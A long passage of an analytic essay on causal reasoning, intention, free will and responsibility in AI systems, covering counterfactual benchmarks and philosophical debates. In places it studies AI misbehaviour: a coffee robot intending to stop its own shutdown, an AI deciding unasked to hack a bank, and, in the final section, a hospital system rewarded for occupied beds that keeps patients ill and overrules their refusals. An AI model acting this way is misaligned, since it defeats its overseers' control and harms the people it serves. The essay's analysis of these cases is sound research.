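Bob's question about cycling is on the second rung. It asks for the probability that he loses weight if he cycles, and he can find out by getting on a bicycle. The holiday is different because it is over. To ask about it, Bob has to start from what actually happened, including the weight he gained, and imagine changing one thing. Only the holiday question fits the formula that Moruzzi herself gives for the third rung, which takes the actual action and its actual result as given. (She writes that Bob can identify Italian food as the cause if he would probably have gained the weight without it. It should be the other way round.)

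Her second step therefore depends on what "counterfactual" means. If it means any imagined situation that someone hasn't experienced, then planning for new situations involves counterfactuals almost by definition. But that sense also covers every second-rung question about an untried action. In Pearl's stricter sense, which Moruzzi adopts, the step doesn't follow. Bob can predict that cycling will work if he knows that exercise uses energy and that cycling is exercise. He doesn't need to know whether he would have lost weight last year without basketball.

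Richens and Everitt's converse theorem supports this objection, because the causal model it relies on only has to predict the effects of interventions.

Moruzzi's third step is more plausible, though mainly as a claim about efficiency. An agent with a less modular model might have to relearn more after a change, but it could still make good decisions. Nayebi does derive a kind of modularity from good performance, but only for agents whose tests come in separate blocks.

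Moruzzi also asks whether a system with enough computing power to test every possible scenario could reach the third rung without prior knowledge, a question that mathematicians can now answer.

### What no experiment can settle

Even if someone ran every possible experiment on a system and knew all the results exactly, many different sets of mechanisms could have produced those results. If all these sets gave the same answer to every counterfactual question, the third rung would *collapse* into the second, and the experiments would settle the counterfactual questions too.

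The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that the rungs almost never collapse. Bareinboim and colleagues explain "almost never" by imagining that someone draws the system's true mechanisms at random. Whatever the probability distribution, as long as it is smooth, the chance of drawing mechanisms for which the rungs collapse is zero. A system that had tested every scenario would therefore still need some assumption about the mechanisms. (There is no such problem in the other direction. As *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains, the answers to counterfactual questions determine the effects of interventions, which in turn determine what an observer would see.)

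Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a variation on an example of Pearl's. Suppose a patient's recovery depends on a hidden factor that behaves like a fair coin. In the *fixed* model, she recovers on heads and dies on tails, whatever the doctor does. In the *reversal* model, the same happens without treatment, but treatment reverses the result.

| Hidden coin | Fixed model, untreated | Fixed model, treated | Reversal model, untreated | Reversal model, treated |
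|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Dies |
| Tails | Dies | Dies | Dies | Recovers |

There is one recovery in every column, so under both models a perfect randomised trial would find that half the patients recover with treatment and half without it. But the models differ on whether a patient who died after treatment would have survived without it. Under the fixed model, her coin must have landed tails and she would have died anyway, so her probability of surviving without treatment is 0. Under the reversal model, her coin must have landed heads and she would have lived, so the probability is 1.

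Some people have doubted that a question means anything if no experiment can answer it. Bareinboim and colleagues cite the statistician Philip Dawid as a sceptic about the third rung. But the reversal model describes an ordinary situation, in which a drug helps half the population and harms the other half. The theorem is about what remains unknown while the coin is hidden. If researchers later found a gene that played the part of the coin, they could run a separate trial on each half and discover which model was right.

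In exceptional cases, for instance when nothing depends on chance, a question about what would have happened can be the same as a question about what will happen if the agent acts. A chess player who wonders what would have happened to the position if she had moved her knight can find out by putting the pieces back and moving it.

Nayebi draws a similar conclusion about agents that pursue many goals. If an agent makes the best possible choice on all of Nayebi's test goals, an observer can recover the exact probability that each action leads to each new state. Nayebi states that these probabilities do not, in general, determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. That also depends on how the chance events behind different actions are connected, as the coin connects the treated and untreated outcomes. Environments without chance are again an exception.

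This result concerns what an observer can infer, but the two coin models also show what an agent doesn't need to know. Any given rule for deciding whom to treat produces the same recovery rate in both models, so an agent's decisions would be no worse if it had no idea which model was right or firmly believed the wrong one. I think this defeats Moruzzi's second step in its strict sense, because an agent can make the best possible decisions about new patients without knowing what would have happened to any of the earlier ones.

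### What counterfactuals are good for

Moruzzi could reply that agency involves more than choosing the next action. She writes that frames help agents learn from single experiences, and that thinking about the past shows which part of a frame was responsible for a change. She also writes that counterfactual reasoning is a condition for giving good explanations and bearing responsibility.

Her point about single experiences is the most relevant to decision-making. Suppose the coin is a lasting trait of the patient, and the illness is mild and comes back every winter. The doctor treats the patient and she gets worse. Under the reversal model, this result means she will do better next winter without the treatment. Under the fixed model, the treatment makes no difference to her. The doctor should therefore leave her untreated next time, even if he doesn't know which model is right.

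To decide, he has to infer a hidden fact from what happened, keep it fixed and imagine a different action. These are the steps of counterfactual reasoning. But his question is about next winter, and a trial that followed patients for two winters could also answer it. A robust decision-maker needs to be able to reason this way whenever hidden facts persist from one decision to the next, but it doesn't follow that it needs knowledge that experiments couldn't supply.

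*Credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier step led to a result, doesn't always require counterfactuals. The game-playing program learned to take the key before opening the door by playing many times, without working out what would have happened if it had taken the coin. But repetition is slow, and some mistakes are too harmful to repeat. An agent that can work out which decision caused a crash after a single crash has an advantage over one that has to crash several more times.

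Judging someone's past decisions does require the third rung. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug: 25% of patients would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. The doctors in the example give it mostly to patients with high blood pressure. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, while about 90% of the untreated patients who lived would have died with it. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the doctors knew what they were doing.

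Someone who only wants a good policy for future patients does not need this analysis. By my calculation from the same model, 44% of patients survive under the doctors' choices. Patients with high blood pressure always survive if they get the drug, and 70% of them survive without it. Other patients do much better without it. If the doctors gave the drug to all patients with high blood pressure and no others, 47% of patients would survive. Ordinary trials could establish all of this.

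Explanations and blame depend on counterfactuals in a way that decisions about future patients do not. Saying that a treatment killed a patient usually means that she would have lived without it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises the definitions that Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed. Under these definitions, whether one event caused another depends on a causal model and on the circumstances, and what counts as an explanation also depends on which circumstances an agent considers possible. If an agent thinks that either coin model might be true, it can't tell whether the treatment killed her.

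Experiments can sometimes narrow the range of possible answers, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) takes this approach. Suppose a trial finds that a drug raises the recovery rate from 10% to 90%. Of every 90 patients who recover with the drug, at most 10 would have recovered anyway, so at least 80 owe their recovery to it. In the coin example, the same reasoning leaves every answer from 0% to 100% open. It is therefore easier to assign credit or blame for a large effect than for one that seems to be zero on average.

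A decision-maker's goal may also refer to what would have happened. Suppose a hospital forbids any treatment that leaves a patient worse off than she would otherwise have been. The treatment harms nobody in the fixed model, but in the reversal model it kills half of the people who receive it, all of whom would have lived without it. A system must take this difference into account to obey the hospital's rule, though not to maximise recoveries. This seems to me a better argument for third-rung knowledge than the one from generalisation, though it applies only to agents with such goals.

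### Can language models infer what was hidden?

Pearl and Mackenzie placed machine learning on the first rung in 2018, before anyone could ask a general-purpose language model what would happen if a shop doubled its prices. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) still lists causality among four foundational problems for language models. But researchers can now test directly whether a system can answer a causal question.

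Many tests share the flaw in Bob's question about cycling. They are worded as counterfactuals but require only second-rung reasoning. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain that answering a real counterfactual question takes three steps. *Abduction* infers the hidden facts from what happened, *intervention* changes the action while keeping those facts the same, and *prediction* works out the new result. If the question already supplies all the facts, the model can skip abduction and only has to calculate an answer from the new inputs.

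They therefore gave models short computer programs with a hidden input. One example takes a number $x$ and a hidden whole number $r$ between 2 and 8. If $x$ is more than 15, the program returns $x + r$ when $r$ is below 5, and $r \times x$ otherwise. If $x$ is 15 or less, it returns $r - x$. Suppose the program received 20 and returned 23. The hidden number must have been 3, so the program would have returned −7 if it had received 10. Running it again with 10 wouldn't necessarily give this answer, because it might draw a different hidden number.

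Each counterfactual question was paired with an interventional question that used the same program but revealed the hidden number $r$. Any difference between the two scores therefore comes from having to infer $r$, not from the difficulty of reading the program. When several values of $r$ fit the observed result, a model had to give every answer that those values allowed.

Vashishtha and colleagues found that models did well when they were given the hidden number but consistently failed at abduction, the step of inferring it. When o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet had to infer the number, their accuracy fell by 25–40%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the good scores, because the researchers generated many new programs and removed duplicates. They also wrote everyday arithmetic problems in the same style, such as one about an office party where the bill includes a service fee that the story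 doesn't reveal.

Training reduced the weakness, and reinforcement learning worked better than imitation. Small Qwen models trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning improved on programs like those in their training set but got worse on programs with a different structure. Reinforcement learning made the models 1.5 to 2 times as accurate on unfamiliar kinds of program, and they also improved on the arithmetic problems, although they had trained only on code.

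*Better Think Thrice* (2026) offers one explanation for the original weakness. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so models have to learn from records of what did happen and extrapolate to cases the records don't cover. This may be partly right, and it would explain why code is such useful training material, since a computer can rerun the program with the same hidden number and check the answer. But the models in the coding experiment had trouble with the first step, which was more a matter of inferring what had already happened than of imagining an alternative.

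These scores are also more than a year old. GPT-5 did far better than o4-mini on the task with the machine and four objects, so newer models may well have closed much of the gap between interventional and counterfactual questions. A newer test, *METER* (2026), uses the same passage for questions about causes, interventions and counterfactuals, so that a model can't do better on one kind of question just because its passages are easier. It has 4,145 multiple-choice questions of each kind, with five options. Its counterfactual questions only have to change a past event, so how much abduction they require depends on how much each passage leaves unstated.

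All these tests measure whether a model can *calculate* a counterfactual. A program's code completely describes its mechanisms, so the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't prevent a model that can read the code from working out what would have happened. A medical system seldom has a comparably complete description of a patient, so the ability to score perfectly on *Executable Counterfactuals* would not help it choose between the two coin models.

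### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) develops in detail the objection that language models answer causal questions only by repeating what people have written. It starts from Pearl's remark that large models were "castles in the air" with no foundations.

They point out that people can learn that it gets colder higher up a mountain either by taking measurements at different altitudes and inferring the relationship, or by reading about it on Wikipedia. They argue that only the measurements provide what we mean by understanding. A model that learns from text will also pick up false claims, which explains why it is sometimes right about causes and sometimes wrong.

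The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out learning about causes by reading, because it assumes that the data don't already include causal knowledge. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, probably because rich countries have more of both. Figures on chocolate and prizes can't establish that chocolate doesn't cause prizes, but a text can state it. Zečević and colleagues call a model of such statements a *meta* causal model. Its variables are facts about another causal model, so observing them is enough to answer second-rung questions about chocolate.

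They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if the answer was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce its training error. They acknowledge that the conjecture's claims about training are practically impossible to verify, so they tested only how well models answered. The table gives their results for prompts without worked examples.

| | Everyday physics (36 questions) | Chains of letters (20) | Chains of words (15) | Chains of invented words (6 of the 15) |
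|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 61% | 45% | 33% | 0 |
| Luminous | 11% | 50% | 47% | 3 |
| OPT | 19% | 20% | 27% | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 100% | 87% | 6 |

A typical letter question is whether A causes C, given that A causes B and B causes C. The results for the three older models fit the parrot description fairly well. GPT-3 answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, but answered correctly when the prompt added that this is what most people say. The added words hinted that the question was a trick but gave no new information about weights.

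GPT-4 did much better, but Zečević and colleagues had published some of the questions before it was trained, and they suspect that it had seen the physics questions and the chains of letters. The questions with invented words are a better control, because what a "quab" causes is not in any encyclopedia. GPT-4 answered all six of them correctly. With worked examples in the prompt, it also answered all 15 questions about chains of words correctly, using only the information in each question.

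GPT-4 probably learned the pattern of such arguments from text and filled in the new words. But applying a general rule to unfamiliar things is a large part of what people mean by reasoning, so comparing GPT-4 to a parrot for doing this is not much of a criticism. Six short questions are not much evidence, but later experiments support the same conclusion, using problems whose answers the models could not have looked up. GPT-5 worked out by experiment which objects switched on a machine, and models could calculate what newly generated programs would do with a different input.

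The claim that reading can't provide understanding is also hard to maintain. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never examined the data, and a doctor who learned it from a textbook can still use it to advise a patient. Zečević and colleagues themselves call a system "causal" with respect to a question if it can answer with the right causal fact, wherever that fact came from. By that definition, even a system that only repeats causal facts is causal with respect to the questions it answers correctly.

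The objection is stronger as a warning about where a model's causal beliefs come from. If most texts about a treatment present a correlation as a cause, a model that learned from them may do the same, and reasoning logically from that false premise won't correct it. To find the mistake, the model would need data from a trial or permission to run one.

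## Intention, free will and responsibility in humans and machines

A system could predict the effects of its actions perfectly and still only be carrying out someone else's plan. When we call an action a person's own, we usually imply that she meant to do it and could have done something else. People disagree about whether a machine could meet these conditions and what would follow if it did.

### Intended effects and side effects

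*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) introduces a causal definition of intention with an example. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He causes and foresees both outcomes, but only the payout is his reason for acting. Under the paper's definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing the same outcome from another action would make that action just as good for the agent.

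Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 6, and he doesn't care about the car.

| | Burn the garage | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 |
| If the insurer pays either way | 4 | 10 |
| If the car burns either way | 4 | 0 |

Bob intended to get the insurance payout, because if the insurer paid him anyway, he would do better not to burn the garage. He didn't intend to destroy Alice's car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

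Some reasons are only strong enough in combination. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill. Say each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, so that donating is worth 6 overall. If she got one of the benefits anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 4, but with two it would be worth 8. Ward and colleagues therefore allow an agent to intend a set of outcomes together. Leaving aside a refinement for chance, an agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ for which

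$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}],$$

and no smaller part of $Y$ would do. The right-hand side is the expected utility of following $\hat{\pi}$ while the outcomes in $Y$ still turn out as they would have under $\pi$. Any two of Alice's benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. Her donation also signs her up for a newsletter, which she doesn't intend, because adding it to a set makes no difference.

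The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off before it finishes. It intends each of these steps because it could skip any that were certain to happen anyway. A system with a harmless goal can therefore intend things that nobody asked it to do.

What an agent intends depends on its own beliefs. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's own causal model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he didn't intend this death. But the definition doesn't help with Davidson's unnerved climber, who knows what loosening his grip will do. It is unclear whether he decided to let go, and the definition assumes that he did.

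### Testing a system for intentions

An AI system's causal model is hard to discover, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system would make the best possible decision under every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains from the change.

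They first apply their test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Researchers had trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for going to the end. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it. By this test, the second program intended to get the coin.

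They then gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already said "banana", it stopped hinting, but if the user said "apple", it kept trying. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

In a less artificial example, a user feared he was having a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests it had intended to get him to seek help.

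The last example shows a problem with the test. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. If we apply the test mechanically, it implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Perhaps GPT-4 hadn't recognised the instructions until he named the explosive, in which case it was in the same position as Louis. Or perhaps it had recognised them, and the name only made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The two responses are compatible with either explanation.

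These were a few hand-picked exchanges with a model from 2023, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how often language models act on intentions. They also show that a system can intend a goal that isn't its own, since the banana goal came from the experimenters. The first CoinRun program is closer to having a goal of its own, because nobody wanted it to ignore coins and run to the end. To find out whether it intended to reach the end, someone would have to guarantee that it got there and see whether it stopped running.

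### List's three conditions for free will

People don't choose their upbringing or their genes either, and we still hold them responsible for what they do. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, therefore looks for a definition of free will that doesn't require control over everything that shaped the agent. He proposes three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: the agent acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
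- *Alternative possibilities*: at least sometimes, more than one course of action is open to it.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A sleepwalker who hurts someone doesn't meet these conditions, while someone who planned the same injury does. Judges distinguish the two cases without asking whether the defendant could have broken the laws of nature.

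To decide whether an AI system meets the conditions, List follows Dennett's intentional stance and asks whether we explain the system better by supposing that it does. He thinks we have good reason to attribute beliefs and goals to many AI systems, because describing only their algorithms would miss much of what they can do. Explanations that appeal to beliefs and goals also assume that the agent had options. When we explain why someone voted for one party, for example, we assume that she could have voted for another.

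The obvious difficulty for free will in machines is that computers are largely deterministic. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Imagine a delivery robot that wants to drop off a parcel and believes that two roads are equally fast. Thousands of detailed machine states fit this description, some leading to the left-hand road and others to the right. Both roads are therefore possible given what the robot wants and believes, even though its exact machine state allows only one. For List, only what is possible at the level of wants and beliefs matters for free will, since we explain choices at that level.

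A sceptic will say that the same is true of a coin, which can land either way if we ignore the details of its spin. List has to use his other conditions to exclude the coin, which fails them because supposing that it has goals explains nothing. He excludes thermostats and chess computers on similar grounds, since we can explain them at least as simply without mentioning choice. But he says that if a system were so complex that no other kind of explanation was feasible, we could attribute free will to it as we do to people.

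This seems to make free will depend on how good our other explanations are. If researchers found a simple account of how a chatbot's circuits work, it would be odd to conclude that the chatbot had just lost its free will. List can avoid this by treating a successful explanation as evidence of free will rather than as what free will consists in. But then a simple account of the chess computer doesn't prove that it makes no choices.

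In the 2026 version of *Can AI systems have free will?*, List says that he aims to set out the criteria for free will, not to settle whether any current system meets them. Others have gone further. In a study reported in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, Martela concludes that Voyager, an AI agent that plays Minecraft, has free will in a functional sense.

Critics object that List's account leaves out consciousness. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates functional autonomy from conscious autonomy, and cites evidence that people attribute free will to a robot only if they presume it is conscious. This evidence is a good reason to think the everyday idea of free will includes consciousness. It doesn't refute List, who deliberately uses a less demanding idea and accepts that something could have free will without experiencing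 anything.

### Do the neurons do all the causing?

Causal control faces an older objection. When Ann raises her arm to vote "yes", neurons fire and her muscles contract. If the firing was enough to raise her arm, her intention seems to have contributed nothing. Philosophers call this the *exclusion problem*, because a complete physical cause appears to exclude any other. *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter, 2025) describes a version based on neuroscience, in which neural and biochemical activity produces all our behaviour and mental states are by-products that influence nothing. One can make the same argument about a computer, with circuits in place of neurons.

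List replies with an interventionist idea of causation, in which a cause is whatever makes the difference to an effect. A state makes the difference to an action if the agent would still have acted that way in similar circumstances with the state, and would not have acted that way without it.

| | With it, would Ann's arm go up? | Without it, would her arm stay down? |
|---|---|---|
| Her intention to vote "yes" | Yes | Yes |
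| The exact pattern of firing in her brain | Yes | Probably not |

The second row fails because many slightly different patterns could have realised the same intention. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, Ann would still have intended to vote "yes" and raised her arm. So the difference-maker is her intention rather than the exact pattern. For the same reason, someone who wanted to change her vote would do better to give her an argument than to interfere with single neurons.

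The reply is limited because some philosophers take a cause to be something that *produces* its effect, and on that view a neuron can do all the producing, regardless of what made the difference. There is also a physical difference-maker, which is that Ann's brain is in *any one* of the patterns that realise her intention. This doesn't compete with the intention, since the two always occur together. The reply still seems sufficient for an account of causal agency, which concerns what would change under intervention.

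The objection applies equally to brains and machines, so nobody can consistently use it to deny intentions to a chatbot while granting them to Ann. The reply also applies to both, since the same language model can run on different chips, with different electrical events, and still give much the same answers. But the reply doesn't provide evidence that a particular system has an intention for the circuits to realise. With people, we have that evidence from everyday life, because changing their information and motives changes what they do. With a machine, someone has to look for it, although the search is easier in one respect because an experimenter can set a network's internal states directly, as in the experiment that swapped Texas for California.

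### The agent as the source

Some philosophers object that explaining Ann's raised arm by her intention leaves out Ann. On their view, known as *agent causation*, the agent herself causes her action, not some state or event inside her. Many scientists and philosophers find this mysterious, but Potter and Mitchell (2022) argue in *Naturalising Agent Causation* that it needn't be, and that a whole organism can cause things in a way that we can't reduce to the activity of its parts.

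They set out eight criteria, which *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* lists in its discussion of free will. The first four are thermodynamic autonomy (roughly, the system keeps itself going with energy from its surroundings), persistence, activity that comes from within, and integration of the parts into a whole. The next two are that low-level physical details do not fully determine what happens next, and that many low-level states can realise the same higher-level one. The last two are a history that has shaped the system, and norms that apply to the system as a whole, so that things can go well or badly for it.

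A language model meets the criterion about many low-level states and, because of its training, arguably the one about history. It does badly on several others because it does nothing to secure its own energy, usually waits for a prompt, and runs on hardware that engineers design to make low-level events as predictable as possible.

These criteria describe living things well, but it is less clear that they all matter in determining who is the source of an action. A hospital patient whose heart and lungs depend on machines can still be the source of a decision to refuse further treatment.

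Traditional agent causation has a different problem. Any experiment that changes what Ann does must change something in her or around her, so no experiment could show whether Ann or her states caused the action. Potter and Mitchell's version is easier to test, but it is also closer to List's. Potter answers the exclusion problem by arguing that behaviour depends mainly on what a system's states mean to it, rather than on the physical details that happen to realise that meaning.

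### Is sampling choosing?

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models have the kind of free will that moral responsibility requires. He argues that a responsible agent must be able to make commitments, which means treating an action as its own and being answerable for it, and that these commitments must mean something to the agent. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only faulty, because its reading has meaning only for the people who use it. Keshet believes that the outputs of language models also have meaning only for the people who use them.

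Keshet's title refers to how these models produce text. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, the same question may get different answers when it is repeated. Keshet is right that this variation isn't choice, since a random number determines the answer. But it doesn't follow that the model makes no choices, because developers can switch off the randomness and always take the most probable token. The question would then be whether the process that made "yes" more probable involved anything like weighing reasons, which can't be determined from how tokens are sampled.

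One objection Keshet considers comes from functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a machine with the right organisation would have real beliefs. He replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. This is a good answer to someone who looks only at behaviour. But most functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, and Keshet gives them no way to check whether a suitably organised system lacks that meaning.

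Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if prior causes determined it, provided that the agent responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard but says that models fail it because statistical correlations govern what they do. He treats responding to reasons and following correlations as alternatives, but the reply to the exclusion problem suggests that a system can do both. Ann responds to reasons although her neurons follow the laws of physics, and a network might respond to reasons through statistics it has learned.

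His description of training is also incomplete. He writes that developers train models to predict human text and that sampling plays no part in training, but he omits reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on responses it has sampled itself. Such training doesn't give a model commitments, but it does shape the model in addition to text prediction.

Keshet's example about promises is harder to answer. A model may generate an argument that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. We could hold a person to what she said last week. A model that recorded its promises and kept them even when that was inconvenient would at least behave as though it were committed. Keshet would probably still deny that the commitment meant anything to the model.

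### Beliefs that guide answers

Some of this dispute can be tested by experiment. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tests whether internal states that resemble beliefs guide what a model does. The researchers asked two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, questions with a false answer planted in the prompt, such as a claim that New York is the capital of France. Each model reasoned in writing and then gave a final answer, which the researchers counted as its action.

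They measured a belief by copying the model's internal states as it reasoned and inserting each one into a separate run of the same model, which was prompted to describe something. If the resulting text mentioned Paris, that state counted towards Paris. The table gives the median of the true answer's score minus the false answer's, so a negative number means the false answer typically scored higher.

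| What the prompt added to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer's name, in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, credited to a Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer and an order to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Mentioning New York had much less effect than asserting that it was the capital, and a reliable source had more effect than an unreliable one. Both models tended to give the answer that was dominant during their reasoning.

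The researchers then strengthened the internal state for the losing answer during the reasoning, in 100 examples of this task and 100 of another task about what a pronoun refers to. This moved the balance between the two answers in the expected direction in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer, compared with 50% by chance. It did not necessarily change the final answer.

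Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether models can monitor these states. Each model saw 30 examples labelled 1, 2 or 3 for how dominant an answer had been inside it, then labelled new cases without being told what the labels meant. Accuracy ranged from 34% to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers inserted a state representing the false answer, Gemma chose the highest label for that answer in 47% of the factual questions, up from 17%. They call this evidence preliminary, and how a model might use such monitoring to revise its beliefs remains unknown.

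The intervention is the most important result for the exclusion problem because it shows that a state with identifiable content makes some difference to the answer. That state may not be a belief, since strengthening "New York" throughout the reasoning may simply make the model more likely to write "New York". Someone who believed that New York was the capital of France would also give different answers about where the French parliament meets, but the researchers measured only the model's answer to the original question. They also assumed that language models are agents. The results therefore count against Keshet's picture of a model that only follows surface statistics, but they don't address his claim that models never treat an answer as their own.

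### Whom people hold responsible

People will form opinions about these questions whether or not philosophers agree. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online studies with participants from the UK and the US. Everyone read a story about a bank hack involving a person and an AI, and rated each party from 0 to 100. The first study had 50 participants and a single story, in which the user only asks for money and the AI decides to hack. Participants rated the AI 80 as a cause and the user 42.

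The second study divided about 160 people among three versions of the story.

| | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack the bank | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

In the first row, a case of misuse, people held the user mainly responsible, although the AI carried out the hack. In the other two, where the AI did something nobody had asked for, they held the AI mainly responsible. It made almost no difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal.

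Each of the remaining studies recruited 160 people. One swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered a person to hack the bank. Participants gave the person who obeyed a causal rating of over 80 and the AI about 56, so they rated the human as the greater cause whether the human gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse.

Another study added a developer who had either ignored worrying security tests or never run them. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both cases. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI.

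The last study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his causal rating was 25 in this story and 51 in the story with a single AI, although he did the same thing in both.

That drop is a good reason not to treat these ratings as a measure of causation. Participants also said that the hack ordered by the user would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, yet they rated the user as the greater cause. Their idea of a cause evidently includes intention and wrongdoing as well as making a difference to the outcome. Since participants learned from the stories what the AI had decided, the studies can't show whether people would recognise agency in a real system, let alone whether a real system has it.

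### Causing harm and being to blame for it

An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if it contributed to it. A person who breaks a lamp during an epileptic seizure is causally responsible for the damage, but nobody should blame her. Moral responsibility requires more, and List thinks that even free will isn't enough. By his definition, many animals may have free will, but he doesn't think they can be morally responsible, because they can't think in moral terms.

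Intention doesn't determine blame either. Bob didn't intend to destroy Alice's car, but he is certainly to blame, because he knew what the fire would do and lit it anyway. In law, someone who blows up a plane to collect insurance on it *indirectly* intends the passengers' deaths, even if he doesn't want them to die. Ward and colleagues define only direct intention, so a system could pass their test for harmless intentions and still do serious harm as a foreseen side effect.

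The AI that decided by itself to hack the bank caused the loss. It also intended the hacking as a means of getting the money, if it would have left the bank alone had the money been certain to arrive some other way. To blame it, we would need to think that it could understand why theft is wrong and refrain for that reason. Producing the sentence "theft is wrong" wouldn't be enough to show that it could.

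The AI's guilt would not reduce anyone else's. If a dog escapes because two people each left a gate unlocked, both may be fully to blame. Keshet concludes that responsibility for language models stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. One can agree that they are responsible without accepting his view that the models have no agency. A developer who skips the security tests is at fault whether or not the system she releases makes choices.

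Some writers fear a *responsibility gap*, in which an autonomous system does harm and no human is responsible for it. Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to this idea, because participants readily held the developer responsible. But the worry is whether it would be fair to blame a developer for something she couldn't foresee or control. That depends on what she knew and could have prevented, which a survey of onlookers can't establish.

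## Whether causal agency makes decisions reliable

A system can have an accurate causal model, choose its actions for their consequences, and still do things that nobody wants, because it may pursue a goal other than the intended one or do something it has no authority to do. Better causal knowledge prevents only the bad decisions that result from a false causal model.

In the hospital example, 75% of patients recover if everyone gets the treatment and 60% if nobody does, so a system with an accurate model of this and the goal of maximising recoveries will treat everyone. But if the hospital's software rewards the system for occupied beds, and patients who don't recover stay longer, the system will treat nobody, because that keeps 40% of patients in bed instead of 25%. A more accurate model makes this system better at keeping people ill. Richens and Everitt's proof that a causal model is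 enough for low regret holds for any goal that depends on the same variables, including harmful ones.

Now suppose the goal is recovery, as intended, but one patient in ten refuses the drug. If the system respects the refusals, 73.5% of patients recover, and if it overrules them, 75% do. A system that counts only recoveries will overrule them.

The system's designers could add a penalty to its goal for overruling a patient's refusal. Each overruled refusal gains 0.15 recoveries on average, so any larger penalty would stop the system from doing it. Exceeding its authority would then be a case of having the wrong goal. This works for limits that designers can list in advance, but permissions also change, as when a patient withdraws her consent halfway through treatment. People can also enforce a limit from outside, for example by locking the drug cabinet, without knowing the system's goal.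 It is therefore useful to distinguish exceeding authority from having the wrong goal.

### How a system learns the wrong goal

A system can learn the wrong goal even if its designers reward the right thing. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that Richens and Everitt's theorem takes the agent's goal as given. A trained system has to learn its goal, and it may learn one that matches the intended goal only under training conditions. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

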